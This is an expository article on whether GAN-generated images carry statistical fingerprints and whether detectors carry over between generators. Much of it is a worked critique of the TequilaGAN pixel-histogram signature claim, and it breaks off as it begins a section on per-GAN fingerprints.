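# Statistical fingerprints of GAN-generated images and whether they carry over to other generators

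## How GANs make images and what counts as a statistical fingerprint

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train against each other until one of them can produce new images resembling a given collection. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced GANs in 2014. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) traces how their output went from small, rough pictures to photorealistic portraits within four or five years. People now struggle to tell the best GAN portraits from photographs. The survey *GAN-generated Faces Detection* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) puts human accuracy at about 50 to 60%, where guessing gives 50%. Software often does far better on the same kind of image, because generated images differ from photographs in statistics that people don't notice. A fingerprint is a stable statistical trace that a generator leaves in its images, whatever they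 depict. Researchers disagree about whether the trace belongs to GANs as a class, to one particular model, or to a component that many models share.

### From random numbers to a picture

The generator takes a list of random numbers and turns it into an image. The discriminator takes an image and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image is real. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) compares them to a counterfeiter and the police. Each training step draws a batch of photographs and a batch of random lists. The discriminator's weights then shift so that its output rises on photographs and falls on generated images, and the generator's weights shift so that the discriminator's output on generated images rises. With x for a real image, z for the random list, G(z) for the generated image and D for the discriminator's output, both networks act on one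 quantity, in opposite directions:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The symbol E stands for an average over many images. In practice the generator usually maximises log D(G(z)) instead, because the original form gives it almost no gradient while its images are still easy to reject. The generator never receives the photographs themselves, only a gradient passed back through the discriminator, which gives the direction to move each weight to make the output score as more real. Developers discard the discriminator after training, so a detector of GAN images is normally a separate program.

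*Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Radford, Metz and Chintala, 2015) introduced DCGAN, which set the pattern for the generator's layers. Its generator starts from 100 random numbers. A matrix multiplication turns these into a 4×4 grid with many values at each position. Four transposed convolutions follow, and each doubles the side of the grid, to 8, 16, 32 and finally 64. A transposed convolution inserts zeros between the existing values and then slides a small learned filter across the widened grid, so that each new value is a weighted sum of the values under the filter. The last layer outputs three values per position, for red, green and blue, and squeezes them into the range from −1 to 1. To save the result as an image file, software rescales the values to 0–255 and rounds them.

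A 64×64 colour image has 12,288 values, and this generator computes all of them from 100 numbers by applying the same few filters at every position. The basic reason to expect a fingerprint is that any regularity that the filters or the spacing of the inserted zeros introduce will recur across the whole image and in every image the generator makes.

### The GANs that recur in this literature

Later GANs change different parts of the original design. LSGAN and WGAN-GP change the loss, the formula that training minimises. *Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) introduced LSGAN, which replaces the logarithms in the original loss with squared distances between the discriminator's output and a target value. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) introduced WGAN-GP, which some detection papers call IWGAN. Its predecessor, WGAN, had replaced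 the discriminator's real-or-fake probability with an unbounded score and clipped the network's weights to keep that score from changing too abruptly. WGAN-GP replaces the clipping with a penalty on the size of the score's gradient.

ProGAN, introduced by Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017) in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*, starts training at 4×4 pixels and adds layers until the output reaches 1024×1024. StyleGAN, from *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), builds on ProGAN's networks but starts every image from the same learned 4×4 block of values and feeds in the randomness at the later layers. In *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) scaled up GAN training with BigGAN, which they trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled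 photographs, to produce an image of any class on request.

CycleGAN and StarGAN start from an existing picture instead of random numbers. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, which learns to turn horses into zebras, or photographs into Monets, without matched pairs. A second network must be able to turn the result back into the original picture. *StarGAN* (2017) uses a single generator for many such translations, such as changing hair to several different colours.

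More than one of these names can apply to the same GAN. WGAN-GP is a loss and ProGAN is a way of building and growing networks, and Karras and colleagues trained ProGAN mainly with the WGAN-GP loss, and also with LSGAN's. Two generators with different names may therefore share most of their layers, so a trace common to both is less surprising than it sounds.

### MNIST and CIFAR-10

The earliest claims of a signature common to all GANs rest on two collections of very small images. One is MNIST, which has 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing, according to *The MNIST Database* by LeCun, Cortes and Burges. Each image is grey-scale and measures 28×28 pixels, and each of its 784 pixels is stored as one byte, a whole number from 0 to 255.

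The original MNIST scans were pure black and white, as Idiap's *The MNIST Database of Handwritten Digits* explains. The greys appeared when the makers shrank each digit to fit a 20×20 box and smoothed its edges. Most pixels are plain background or solid stroke, with a thin fringe of greys between. A generator whose output varies smoothly between −1 and 1 has to reproduce that distribution. Whether a near-black pixel in its output counts as exactly black depends on the rounding.

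CIFAR-10 is closer to ordinary photography. It has 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and the UCI Machine Learning Repository lists it as a subset of an older collection called Tiny Images. According to Krizhevsky's home page for the dataset, each image takes up 3,072 bytes, with 1,024 each for red, green and blue. Training on either dataset takes little compute, and the images in both are far smaller than a megapixel portrait.

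### Why a fooled discriminator does not mean equal distributions

On paper, the GAN game has a clean ending. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs

$$D^*(x) = \frac{P_{real}(x)}{P_{real}(x) + P_G(x)}$$

where the two P's are the densities of real and generated images at x. Substitute this into the objective and what remains for the generator to minimise is, up to constants, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ that reaches 0 only when they are identical. At that point the discriminator outputs one half for every image. No fingerprint could exist there, and no detector could beat guessing.

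The argument assumes networks of unlimited capacity and unlimited data. With real networks, the objective does not have the shape that the usual convergence guarantees require, as *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. More fundamentally, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that a generator can win the game and still be far from the real distribution. For a discriminator with p parameters, there is a finite set of images, roughly proportional in size to p, that it cannot distinguish from the full real distribution except by a negligible margin. A generator that produced only those images could keep the discriminator's output at about one half.

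Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, used the birthday paradox to estimate how many distinct images trained GANs produce. If a source has N equally likely outputs, a sample of about √N will probably contain a repeat. They generated batches of faces, used software to pick out the 20 most similar pairs in each batch, and inspected those pairs by eye. For DCGAN, a batch of about 400 contained a near-duplicate at least half the time. That suggests the model produces around 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the 200,000 or so photographs in the training set. The figure is rough because a generator that merely produced one face too often would also yield duplicates, though that too would be a departure from the real distribution.

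The most direct evidence that GAN images are detectable comes from *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017). They trained a DCGAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze the generator, and trained a new discriminator against it. The discriminator's accuracy went to 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates, even when the generator had trained for 25 passes and its samples looked remarkably good. Arjovsky and Bottou explain this result geometrically. *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) gives the example of a 64×64 image, where 100 random numbers determine the colours of 4,096 pixels, so the generated images occupy only a thin sheet within the space of possible images. Real photographs lie on another thin sheet. Two such sheets almost never coincide over any stretch, and Arjovsky and Bottou proved that a perfect discriminator then exists,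 however close together the sheets lie.

So a detector for one known generator is almost guaranteed, at least before anyone compresses or resizes the images. But the proof treats each generator separately, so it does not show whether the boundary that isolates one generator's images is related to the boundary for another's. The dispute over universal signatures is about whether these boundaries are related.

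A difference between two sets of images does not always show which set a single image came from. A DCGAN may produce two nearly identical faces that are each flawless, so that only the repetition is evidence that they were generated. Or suppose that generated images are on average 2 grey levels darker than photographs, and that the brightness of individual images has a standard deviation of 40 in both sets. Comparing ten thousand images of each kind would reveal the difference, at about 3.5 standard errors, but a guess about one image based on its brightness alone would be right only about 51% of the time.

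Many published comparisons are between sets of images. Karras and colleagues assessed ProGAN by taking 7×7-pixel patches from 16,384 images and computing a distance between the real and generated patches, separately for coarse structure and fine detail. On 128×128-pixel faces, the distance for the finest detail fell from 12.99 for an earlier GAN to 2.42 for the finished ProGAN (both in thousandths). ProGAN was much closer to its training data, but this distance can't show whether a particular face is real. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distributions, also compares sets when it pools pixels from many images. A trace that repeats every few pixels is more useful for judging a single image, because one image supplies thousands of measurements of it.

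### The camera as a model

GAN research took the word "fingerprint" from the study of cameras. *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?* (Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues, 2018) started from two kinds of trace that investigators already used to link photographs to their source. The first comes from the individual device. Manufacturing imperfections make some points on a sensor respond slightly more strongly than others to the same light, which leaves a faint pattern, called photo-response non-uniformity, in every photograph the device takes. To expose this pattern, an analyst subtracts a denoised copy from the image, leaving a residual that contains the noise and little of the scene.

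The other trace is specific to the camera model and comes from its software. In most cameras, each point on the sensor records only red, green or blue, and the software estimates the two missing colours from neighbouring points, a step called demosaicing. The estimates leave regular relations between adjacent pixels, which are the same in every unit that runs the same software. JPEG compression also leaves marks, because it cuts an image into blocks of 8×8 pixels, applies a cosine transform to each and rounds the results. How coarsely it rounds varies between makers and settings, but practically every JPEG file has the 8-pixel grid.

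A generator is a long chain of filters, though it has no sensor. Marra and colleagues reasoned that the chain might leave marks in images, as a camera's processing does. The analogy also shows that "fingerprint" can refer to several kinds of trace. A trace might depend on the learned weights of one trained network, as sensor noise depends on one device, or on the architecture, as demosaicing marks depend on the camera model. It might also come from a step that nearly everyone uses, as the JPEG grid does. Finding that kind of trace in ten different GANs would show only that all ten contain the step.

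### Spatial frequency and the spectrum

Some of these traces are easiest to find by measuring how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to the next. Suppose eight neighbouring pixels in a photograph of a plain grey wall each have the value 100. Adding 5 to every other pixel and subtracting 5 from the rest changes the row to 105, 95, 105, 95 and so on. The row still looks grey on a screen.

A Fourier transform compares the row with waves of different spatial frequencies, meaning the number of cycles that fit into a given distance. At zero cycles it gives 800, which is the average brightness times eight. At four cycles, the fastest alternation that eight pixels can hold, it gives 40, which comes from the invisible ripple. At every other frequency it gives exactly 0. This list of strengths by frequency is the row's spectrum.

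For a whole image, the Fourier transform is applied both horizontally and vertically, and the resulting spectrum can be shown as a picture. By convention, gradual changes in the image appear near the centre of the spectrum and rapid ones towards the edges. A clear sky contributes mostly near the centre, while hair, sharp edges and noise contribute further out. A pattern that repeats every two pixels appears as a bright dot at the edge. Averaging the spectra of many images makes the dot clearer, because the pattern stays the same while the scenes vary. An obvious possible cause of such a pattern is upsampling that inserts a zero at every second position.

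### Scoring a detector

Wang and colleagues name two standard tools for evaluating detectors: ROC analysis, which yields the AUC, and precision–recall, which yields average precision (AP). Both metrics are computed from the detector's raw scores, and they can be high even when its verdicts are useless. In a small example, a detector scores five real and five fake images. A higher score means "more likely fake", and the detector calls an image fake when its score exceeds 0.5.

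| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Truth | fake | fake | fake | real | fake | fake | real | real | real | real |
| Precision at each fake | 1/1 | 2/2 | 3/3 | | 4/5 | 5/6 | | | | |

No score reaches 0.5, so the detector labels all ten images real. Its real accuracy, the share of real images it labels correctly, is 100%. Its fake accuracy is 0%. Overall accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing.

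The ranking is still very good. For each of the five fakes, we take the share of images from the top of the list down to that fake that are fake. AP is the average of these shares, 92.7%. AUC is the probability that a random fake scores higher than a random real image. The fake scores higher in 23 of the 25 possible pairs here, so the AUC is 0.92. With a threshold of 0.12, the same detector would get nine of the ten images right.

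This can easily happen when a detector is tested on a new generator, because the trace is present but weaker and all the scores fall together. High AP with 50% accuracy means that the scores still separate real images from generated ones, but the threshold is wrong. Whether that counts as success depends on the use. Someone with labelled samples from the new generator can reset the threshold, but someone checking a single image from an unknown source can't. AP also depends on the proportion of real to generated images. If each real image in the table were repeated a hundred times, AP would fall to about 62% with AUC unchanged, so AP figures from test sets with different proportions aren't comparable.

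### Four things "generalise" can mean

Papers use "generalises" to describe quite different achievements. A detector trained on images of churches from one ProGAN must at least recognise new churches from that same trained network. A harder test keeps the architecture but changes the generator's training data, for example from churches to bedrooms. A different architecture, such as BigGAN, is harder still. The last test uses a different family of generator, such as diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise step by step. Wang and colleagues describe an evaluation framework that tests changes of model and changes of data separately, which is useful because a detector can pass one test and fail the other. Similarity between architectures also matters. Much of StyleGAN's network comes from ProGAN, so success on StyleGAN is weaker evidence of a general trace than success on BigGAN.

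The competing views differ on where along this path a detector should stop working. On the universal-signature view, all GANs differ from photographs in the same way, so a statistic found in a few of them should hold for the rest. If each GAN instead has its own fingerprint, a detector should identify the GAN it was trained on and do badly on others. Researchers who attribute the fingerprint to shared upsampling layers expect it in any generator with those layers, GAN or not. Others study relations in colour and between neighbouring pixels that a camera creates physically and a generator can only imitate. Still others would build detectors that don't depend on any generator's fingerprint, because the next generator may have a different one.

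## The claim of one signature in the pixel values of MNIST and CIFAR-10

*TequilaGAN* (Valle, Cai and Doshi, 2018) made an early and explicit claim that "fake samples produced with GANs have a universal signature". Valle and colleagues accepted that GAN images can fool both people and the discriminator, but thought the underlying pixel values were unlikely to match those of real images as well. They first measured how often each pixel value occurs, which is about the simplest property of an image, and then where in the image the bright pixels lie.

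### Three statistics for comparing sets of images

The KS statistic is the largest gap between the real and the generated cumulative curves, where F(x) is the share of pixels whose value is x or less:

$$D = \max_x |F_{real}(x) - F_{fake}(x)|$$

Suppose five real pixels have the values 0, 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, and five generated ones have 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. At x = 0, the real curve is at 0.6 and the generated curve is at 0.4. The curves coincide from 0.5 upwards, so D is 0.2. D would still be 0.2 if the third generated pixel differed from the third real one by only a millionth of the brightness scale instead of half of it.

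To compute the JSD, an analyst first sorts the pixel values into bins. Let P be the share of real pixels in each bin, Q the share of generated pixels, and M the average of P and Q. Then

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

With one bin for values below 0.25 and another for the rest, the real pixels in the example have shares of 0.6 and 0.4, and the generated ones 0.4 and 0.6. Both entries of M are 0.5. The JSD is 0.029 with base-2 logarithms and 0.020 with natural ones. The JSD is highest when no bin contains pixels from both sets, reaching 1 with base-2 logarithms and about 0.69 with natural ones.

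The spectral centroid comes from audio analysis, where it is the average frequency of a sound, weighted by strength. Valle and colleagues applied it to the columns of an image, where it is the average row, weighted by pixel value. Each weight is the pixel's value divided by the column's sum. A column of four pixels with the values 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 sums to 1, so its centroid is 2×0.2 + 3×0.6 + 4×0.2 = 3.0. An even haze pulls the centroid towards the middle of the column, which is 2.5 here. Adding 0.1 to every pixel, for example, moves the centroid to 2.86.

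### The measurements

For MNIST, Valle and colleagues scaled the pixel values to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and compared the training set with 10,000 images from each of several sources. Two of the sources were GANs with the DCGAN architecture, one trained with the LSGAN loss and the other with WGAN-GP, which they call IWGAN. They trained both until the loss levelled off and the digits looked real. They also included the MNIST test set, adversarial digits, and noise in which each pixel is white with probability 0.13, the average brightness of the training set, and otherwise black. The adversarial digits are real ones altered by the fast gradient sign method, which adds or subtracts a small fixed amount at each pixel to mislead a classifier. On CIFAR-10 they tested only IWGAN.

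| Compared with the training set | KS statistic | JSD |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST test digits | 0.0032 | 0.00003 |
| LSGAN digits | 0.808 | 0.0135 |
| IWGAN digits | 0.702 | 0.0147 |
| Adversarial digits | 0.419 | 0.582 |
| Coin-flip noise | 0.131 | 0.0785 |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.0061 | 0.00005 |
| CIFAR-10 images from IWGAN | 0.0107 | 0.214 |

The test digits are very close to the training digits, and both GANs are far away. LSGAN's distance is about 250 times the test set's by KS and about 470 times by JSD. Valle and colleagues explain the difference with histograms of the pixel values. Real and GAN values both gather near 0 and 1, but only the GAN histograms rise smoothly towards those extremes, with many pixels almost black or almost white. Valle and colleagues found a similar smooth approach to the brightest value on CIFAR-10, and they propose this gradual approach to the extremes as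 the signature.

The centroids supported the same conclusion. Valle and colleagues averaged the centroids over each image and found that the averages for GAN digits were distributed much like those for coin-flip noise. They inferred that GAN digits contain noise spread evenly over the image.

They also tested music and speech. IWGAN was trained on Bach chorales stored as grids of on and off notes, and its output values approached 0 and 1 just as smoothly. Its output also contained 5,029 harmonic transitions that never occur in the training pieces, compared with 429 in held-out chorales. In speech, where real intensities are also continuous, the real and generated distributions were much closer.

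### The search for a cause

Valle and colleagues first suspected that the signature came from the generator's last step. Many generators pass their output through a sigmoid or tanh function, whose curve flattens towards its limits without reaching them. A sigmoid turns an input of −5 into 0.0067 and an input of −10 into 0.00005, and in exact arithmetic no finite input gives 0. Training can move a background pixel towards black, but its effect weakens as the curve flattens.

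To test the idea, they replaced this function with an unbounded linear output or a scaled tanh and kept the discriminator the same. The new generators made only partly convincing digits. Their pixel values clustered around zero alone instead of at both ends of the scale, but the histogram was still smooth.

The grey fringes of the training digits could also have made the generated histogram smooth. To test this, Valle and colleagues set every pixel of the real digits to 0 or 1, with the cut-off at 0.5, and trained generators with linear outputs on these binary images. The real histogram then had only two spikes, but the generated one was as smooth as before.

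The remaining possible explanation was the training method. Backpropagation, which computes how each weight should change, requires functions that are differentiable almost everywhere. In an informal analysis, Valle and colleagues conjectured that networks trained this way are biased towards smooth functions, and that the smooth histogram is a by-product. If this were right, every GAN trained by gradient descent should show the signature, which is why they could call it universal after testing so few.

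### The gap at exact black

The size of the KS figures has a simple arithmetical explanation that isn't in the *TequilaGAN* paper. MNIST images are mostly background pixels, whose value is exactly zero. According to *Spatially-sparse convolutional neural networks* (Graham, 2014), an MNIST image has 150 non-zero pixels on average. The other 634 are 80.9% of its 784 pixels, so the cumulative curve for real digits is already at 0.809 when x is 0.

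A generator could draw perfect digits on a background of 0.001 instead of 0. Its curve would be at 0 when x is 0, so D would be 0.809. Valle and colleagues measured 0.808 for LSGAN, which matches this to within the rounding of Graham's average. In the five-pixel example, generated pixels of 0.001, 0.001, 0.001, 0.5 and 1 would look identical to the real ones and give a two-bin JSD of 0, but D would be 0.6.

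The LSGAN figure almost equals the share of real pixels that are pure black. Any source that never produces an exact zero would score at least as high, however realistic its digits were. IWGAN's lower figure of 0.702 would result if about 11% of its pixels were exactly zero. This can happen with a tanh output, because 32-bit arithmetic rounds the result to exactly −1 when the input is below about −9.

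Similar arithmetic explains the other large figures on MNIST. Coin-flip noise is 87% exact zeros, so its curve is only 0.06 away from the real one at zero. The gap is widest just below 1, where the noise curve is still at 0.87 and the real curve has nearly reached 1, because few real pixels are pure white. D should therefore be about 0.13, and the measured value is 0.131. For the adversarial digits, the gap at zero should be about 0.40 if the alteration brightens half of the background pixels and darkens the rest, and the measured value is 0.419.

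By the KS statistic, random noise with no recognizable digits is about six times closer to real handwriting than LSGAN's output is. JSD gives the opposite, more sensible order, with the noise almost six times further away than LSGAN's output, probably because the bins used for JSD were wide enough to put 0.001 and 0 together.

Valle and colleagues also report a p-value for each comparison, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets came from one distribution. It is 0.0 for both GANs, but also for the real test digits. With n values in one set and m in the other, the test rejects a common distribution at the 5% level when D exceeds

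$$1.358\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}$$

Ten thousand MNIST images contain 7.84 million pixels. With that many values in each sample, the threshold is about 0.0007, and the result for the test digits is more than four times that. The test therefore rejects genuine handwriting, so a rejection can't show that images are fake.

The formula also assumes that the pixels are independent, and neighbouring pixels in a pen stroke clearly aren't. The most cautious alternative is to count each image as a single observation, which raises the threshold to about 0.019. The test digits then pass and both GANs fail. The GANs do differ from MNIST in their raw pixel values, but 0.808 is a poor measure of how much.

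Exact zeros may also affect the centroids. Because each MNIST digit fits a 20×20 box, at least eight of the 28 columns in a typical image are completely black. Computing the centroid of such a column requires dividing by zero, so the software needs a special rule, and the paper doesn't give one. If the background is 0.001 throughout, the column's centroid is at the middle row, which is also the average centroid for noise. Some of the resemblance between GAN digits and noise could therefore come from these empty margins rather than from noise in the digits themselves.

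### Rounding to 256 values

Whether a gap at exact black matters depends on whether a detector receives raw or rounded pixel values. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021) explains that a generator's raw output is floating-point numbers, which need rounding only when someone saves the image. Pictures found online have already been rounded. *StudioGAN* (2022), a benchmark of GANs, recommends rounding both real and generated images to 8 bits before comparing them, and warns that using raw output biases the evaluation.

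On the scale from 0 to 1, neighbouring grey levels in an image file are 1/255 apart, or about 0.0039. Rounding to the nearest level turns every value below 0.002 into exact black. The hypothetical generator with a background of 0.001 would match the real digits perfectly after rounding, and its D would drop from 0.809 to 0. How far the figures for LSGAN and IWGAN would drop depends on how many of their background pixels lie above 0.002. Valle and colleagues don't report that number or mention rounding the generated images.

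They were aware of the underlying mismatch. Their conclusion suggests that a generator might hide the difference by sampling from the same set of possible values as real images, which is 256 values for an ordinary image. They describe this as uncommon and as something a developer would have to train a generator to do. But saving the picture as an ordinary image file already restricts it to those 256 values.

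A detector with access to the raw pixel values would hardly need statistics, since it could label an image as generated if any pixel is not a whole multiple of 1/255. This rule would catch images from practically every GAN, whatever its architecture, so the signature is universal in that narrow sense. But the rule would also mislabel a photograph that someone had blurred or resized in floating-point arithmetic, and it would stop working once an image was saved to a file.

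Rounding may not remove every difference in the histogram, and it can add some. *StudioGAN* notes that NumPy, a numerical library, rounds down when it converts to 8 bits, so a programmer has to add 0.5 to each pixel first. Without that correction, a value of 0.999 becomes 254 instead of 255. If a GAN's whites stopped at 0.999, its saved files would never contain pure white, and a detector could learn to look for the missing level, a real difference that comes from the saving code.

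The real images have similar quirks. *Cold Case* (2019) describes an attempt to rebuild MNIST from the original handwriting scans. The original dataset has substantially more pixels with the value 128, and fewer with 255, than the reconstruction. A slight defect in the original resampling code also left faint periodic patterns in the dark areas of thick characters. The rebuilt images show genuine handwriting, much of it the same digits, but their pixel histogram differs from MNIST's. An image can therefore differ from that histogram simply because it went through different software.

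### CIFAR-10 and the width of the bins

On CIFAR-10 the KS gap nearly vanishes. IWGAN's distance from the training set is less than twice the test set's, compared with about 220 times on MNIST. Both experiments used the same loss and basic architecture, so the difference probably comes from the images. No single value fills four-fifths of a photograph, as black does in MNIST, so a generator that misses exact black by a thousandth adds little to its KS distance. IWGAN's D of 0.0107 is below 0.019, the cautious threshold obtained by counting each image once.

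The speech result also fits this explanation. Real speech intensities were continuous, so the generator did not have to match exact values, and the real and generated distributions were closer. Valle and colleagues themselves connect the smaller distance to the continuous, compressed intensities.

By contrast, the JSD for CIFAR-10 is 0.214, over 4,000 times the figure for the test set and about 15 times the figure for IWGAN on MNIST. Valle and colleagues point to a visible difference in the histograms near the darkest value, which may explain some of this, but the choice of bins could explain much of it.

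Suppose the histogram has 512 bins. The real images contain only 256 different values, so they fill every other bin and leave the rest empty. Raw generator output fills all of them. Even if both sets have the same overall distribution, each pair of neighbouring bins divides the real pixels as 1 and 0 and the generated pixels as ½ and ½. The average M is then ¾ and ¼, and the JSD with natural logarithms is

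$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\tfrac{4}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\log\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\right) \approx 0.216$$

With 256 bins, one for each possible value, the same two sets would have a JSD of about 0. Rounding the generated images would also bring it to about 0, whatever the number of bins. The calculated 0.216 is close to the reported 0.214, but this may be a coincidence, because the paper gives neither the number of bins nor the base of the logarithm it used. Still, the calculation shows that file format alone can produce a JSD of this size.

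### Continuous outputs as the cause

The conjecture about differentiable training can be checked separately from the table. The experiments with linear outputs and binarised digits left continuous output as an obvious possible explanation, since all of these generators had one. A linear output can pass through zero, but nothing holds it there, so it produces exactly 0 no more readily than a sigmoid does. An output clipped at 0 and 1 would give exact black for every input below the lower limit. Clipping is differentiable almost everywhere, so backpropagation can handle it, although a clipped pixel passes back no gradient and may get stuck. Differentiability by itself therefore doesn't rule out exact zeros.

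Continuity does limit what a generator can produce. *Ensembles of Generative Adversarial Networks for Disconnected Data* (Luzi, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2020) proves this for data that fall into separate regions, such as pictures of badgers and pictures of zebras. The random inputs of a generator form one connected space, and a continuous function can't map a connected space onto disconnected pieces. A continuous generator that produces both badgers and zebras must therefore have some probability of producing something in between, however it is trained.

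Binarised digits are an extreme case of such data. Each real image is an isolated point, because no pixel can lie between 0 and 1. As the random input changes gradually from one that gives a 3 to one that gives an 8, some pixels have to pass through grey. This explains why Valle and colleagues still found intermediate values after they removed every grey from the training set. The theorem doesn't determine how common these values must be, so it can't predict the exact shape of the histogram. It also applies to variational autoencoders, which train without a discriminator, so intermediate values aren't specific to GANs.

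The most direct test of the conjecture is a GAN with discrete output. Dong and Yang (2018), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Binary Neurons by End-to-end Backpropagation*, built one for binarised MNIST digits. Each of its 784 output units produces exactly 0 or 1. In the deterministic version, a unit outputs 1 when its sigmoid value exceeds 0.5. In the stochastic version, the sigmoid value is the probability of outputting 1. Neither operation has a useful gradient, so Dong and Yang used the gradient of the sigmoid instead during the backward pass.

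The network learned to draw recognisable digits with the WGAN-GP loss, though Dong and Yang call the results preliminary. Its pixel histogram consists of two spikes, like that of the real data. The spikes can differ only in height, if the generator produces too many or too few white pixels. When Dong and Yang replaced the binary units with ordinary sigmoid ones, the smooth U-shaped histogram appeared.

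Adversarial training by backpropagation is therefore compatible with exact values, and the smooth approach to the extremes comes from the continuous output layer. The conjecture is still partly right, because developers choose continuous outputs to let gradients pass through easily, and Dong and Yang had to use an artificial gradient to train without them. In practice, though, the signature comes from a component that nearly every image generator has, whether or not it is a GAN.

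### The missing test of universality

Calling the signature "universal" also requires evidence that it carries over between GANs. Valle and colleagues showed that both MNIST GANs in the main comparison differ from real digits in a similar-looking way. But both used the DCGAN architecture and differed mainly in their loss, so their similarity is weak evidence about GANs with other layers. Valle and colleagues give no error rate for judging individual images. They also did not fit a detector to LSGAN's images and test it on IWGAN's, so the boundary around one set may be unrelated to the boundary around the other. Only transfer tests between GANs, which other researchers ran later, can show whether the boundaries are related.

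### The limit on detection

A generator could match the pixel histogram exactly and still be detectable. If someone shuffles the pixels within every MNIST image, the collection contains exactly the same values as before, so its KS statistic and JSD relative to the originals are both 0. Yet the shuffled images are easy to tell from the originals. To escape every possible detector, a generator has to match the distribution of whole images.

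Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025), in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, extend the earlier argument about the ideal discriminator, which can only guess once the distributions match, to unequal numbers of real and generated images. Let p(x) and q(x) be the densities of real and generated images, and let π_r and π_f be the proportions of the two kinds among the images to be judged. The best possible detector gives each image the label that is more probable for it. Its accuracy is

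$$\mathrm{Acc}^* = \int \max\{\pi_r\, p(x),\; \pi_f\, q(x)\}\, dx$$

Suppose only two pictures exist. The first makes up 60% of real images and 40% of generated ones, and the second makes up the rest. With equal numbers of real and generated images, the best detector calls the first picture real and the second fake, and it is right 60% of the time. If the generator matched the real proportions, p would equal q and the best accuracy would fall to 50%. In general, the best accuracy when p equals q is the larger of π_r and π_f. If 90% of the images are real, a detector can then be right 90% of the time, but only by calling every image real.

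The proof doesn't show that any existing generator has reached the limit or ever will. Aczel and colleagues forecast that generators will approach it and that detectors will eventually fail.

Their experiments measured how far diffusion models still were from the limit. They trained a separate diffusion model on each of 19 datasets of 32×32-pixel images. For each dataset, they then trained six detectors to tell real images from generated ones, with equal numbers of both, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Four detectors were small convolutional networks, with about 40,000 or 520,000 parameters, that received either the pixels or the spectrum. The other two started from ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million parameters already trained on ImageNet. They trained only the last layer of one and the whole network of the other.

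| Accuracy (%) | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network, pixels | 80.3 | 57.7 |
| Larger network, pixels | 85.1 | 97.7 |
| Smaller network, spectrum | 72.2 | 98.5 |
| Larger network, spectrum | 77.4 | 99.1 |
| ResNet-18, last layer trained | 79.0 | 81.5 |
| ResNet-18, fully trained | 96.0 | 99.9 |
| Average of the six | 81.7 | 89.1 |

Both datasets were well short of the limit. The fully trained ResNet-18 got at least 93.8% right on all 19. These generators are diffusion models, so the figures don't directly test the GANs in *TequilaGAN*. Still, the order of difficulty is the reverse of what the KS statistics would suggest. Valle and colleagues found a very large gap on MNIST and almost none on CIFAR-10, but the best detector here misclassified 4% of MNIST images and only 0.1% of CIFAR-10 images.

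Aczel and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets to complexity, which they measured by how much PNG compression shrinks each dataset. MNIST compressed to 16% of its original size and CIFAR-10 to 70%. They argue that a generator learns simple images almost perfectly, that very diverse images hide its mistakes, and that detection is easiest for datasets between these extremes.

The evidence is stronger for simple datasets than for diverse ones. On CIFAR-10 the smaller pixel-based network did little better than guessing, but the larger one reached 97.7%, so the images did contain mistakes that a detector with enough capacity could find. Colour is also a possible confounder. The four simplest datasets are all grey-scale, and the fully trained ResNet-18 scored at least 99.8% on all eleven colour datasets. Three colour channels give a generator more relations to get wrong, however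 varied the scenes are.

Aczel and colleagues repeated the experiment on OrganAMNIST, a collection of medical scans, at 32×32, 64×64 and 128×128 pixels. Accuracy rose with image size, and all the detectors did very well at 128×128. The diffusion model's images also differed more from the real ones at larger sizes, by a standard measure of image quality, so the detectors had both more image to examine and more generator errors to find. Results on small images like those in MNIST and CIFAR-10 may therefore understate how detectable larger generated images are.

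The choice between pixels and spectrum made the largest difference for the smaller network on CIFAR-10, which scored 57.7% on the pixels and 98.5% on the spectrum. The spectrum is computed from the pixels and adds no information, so the transform must have made an existing trace much easier to learn. That trace probably lies in how values repeat and vary across the image, which a histogram of pixel values doesn't capture.

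## The view that each GAN has a fingerprint of its own

In the same year that Valle and colleagues looked for one signature shared by all GANs, Marra and colleagues looked for a pattern that would distinguish each GAN's images from those of every other GAN. They averaged residuals, as investigators do to find the noise pattern of a single camera sensor.

### Averaging the residuals

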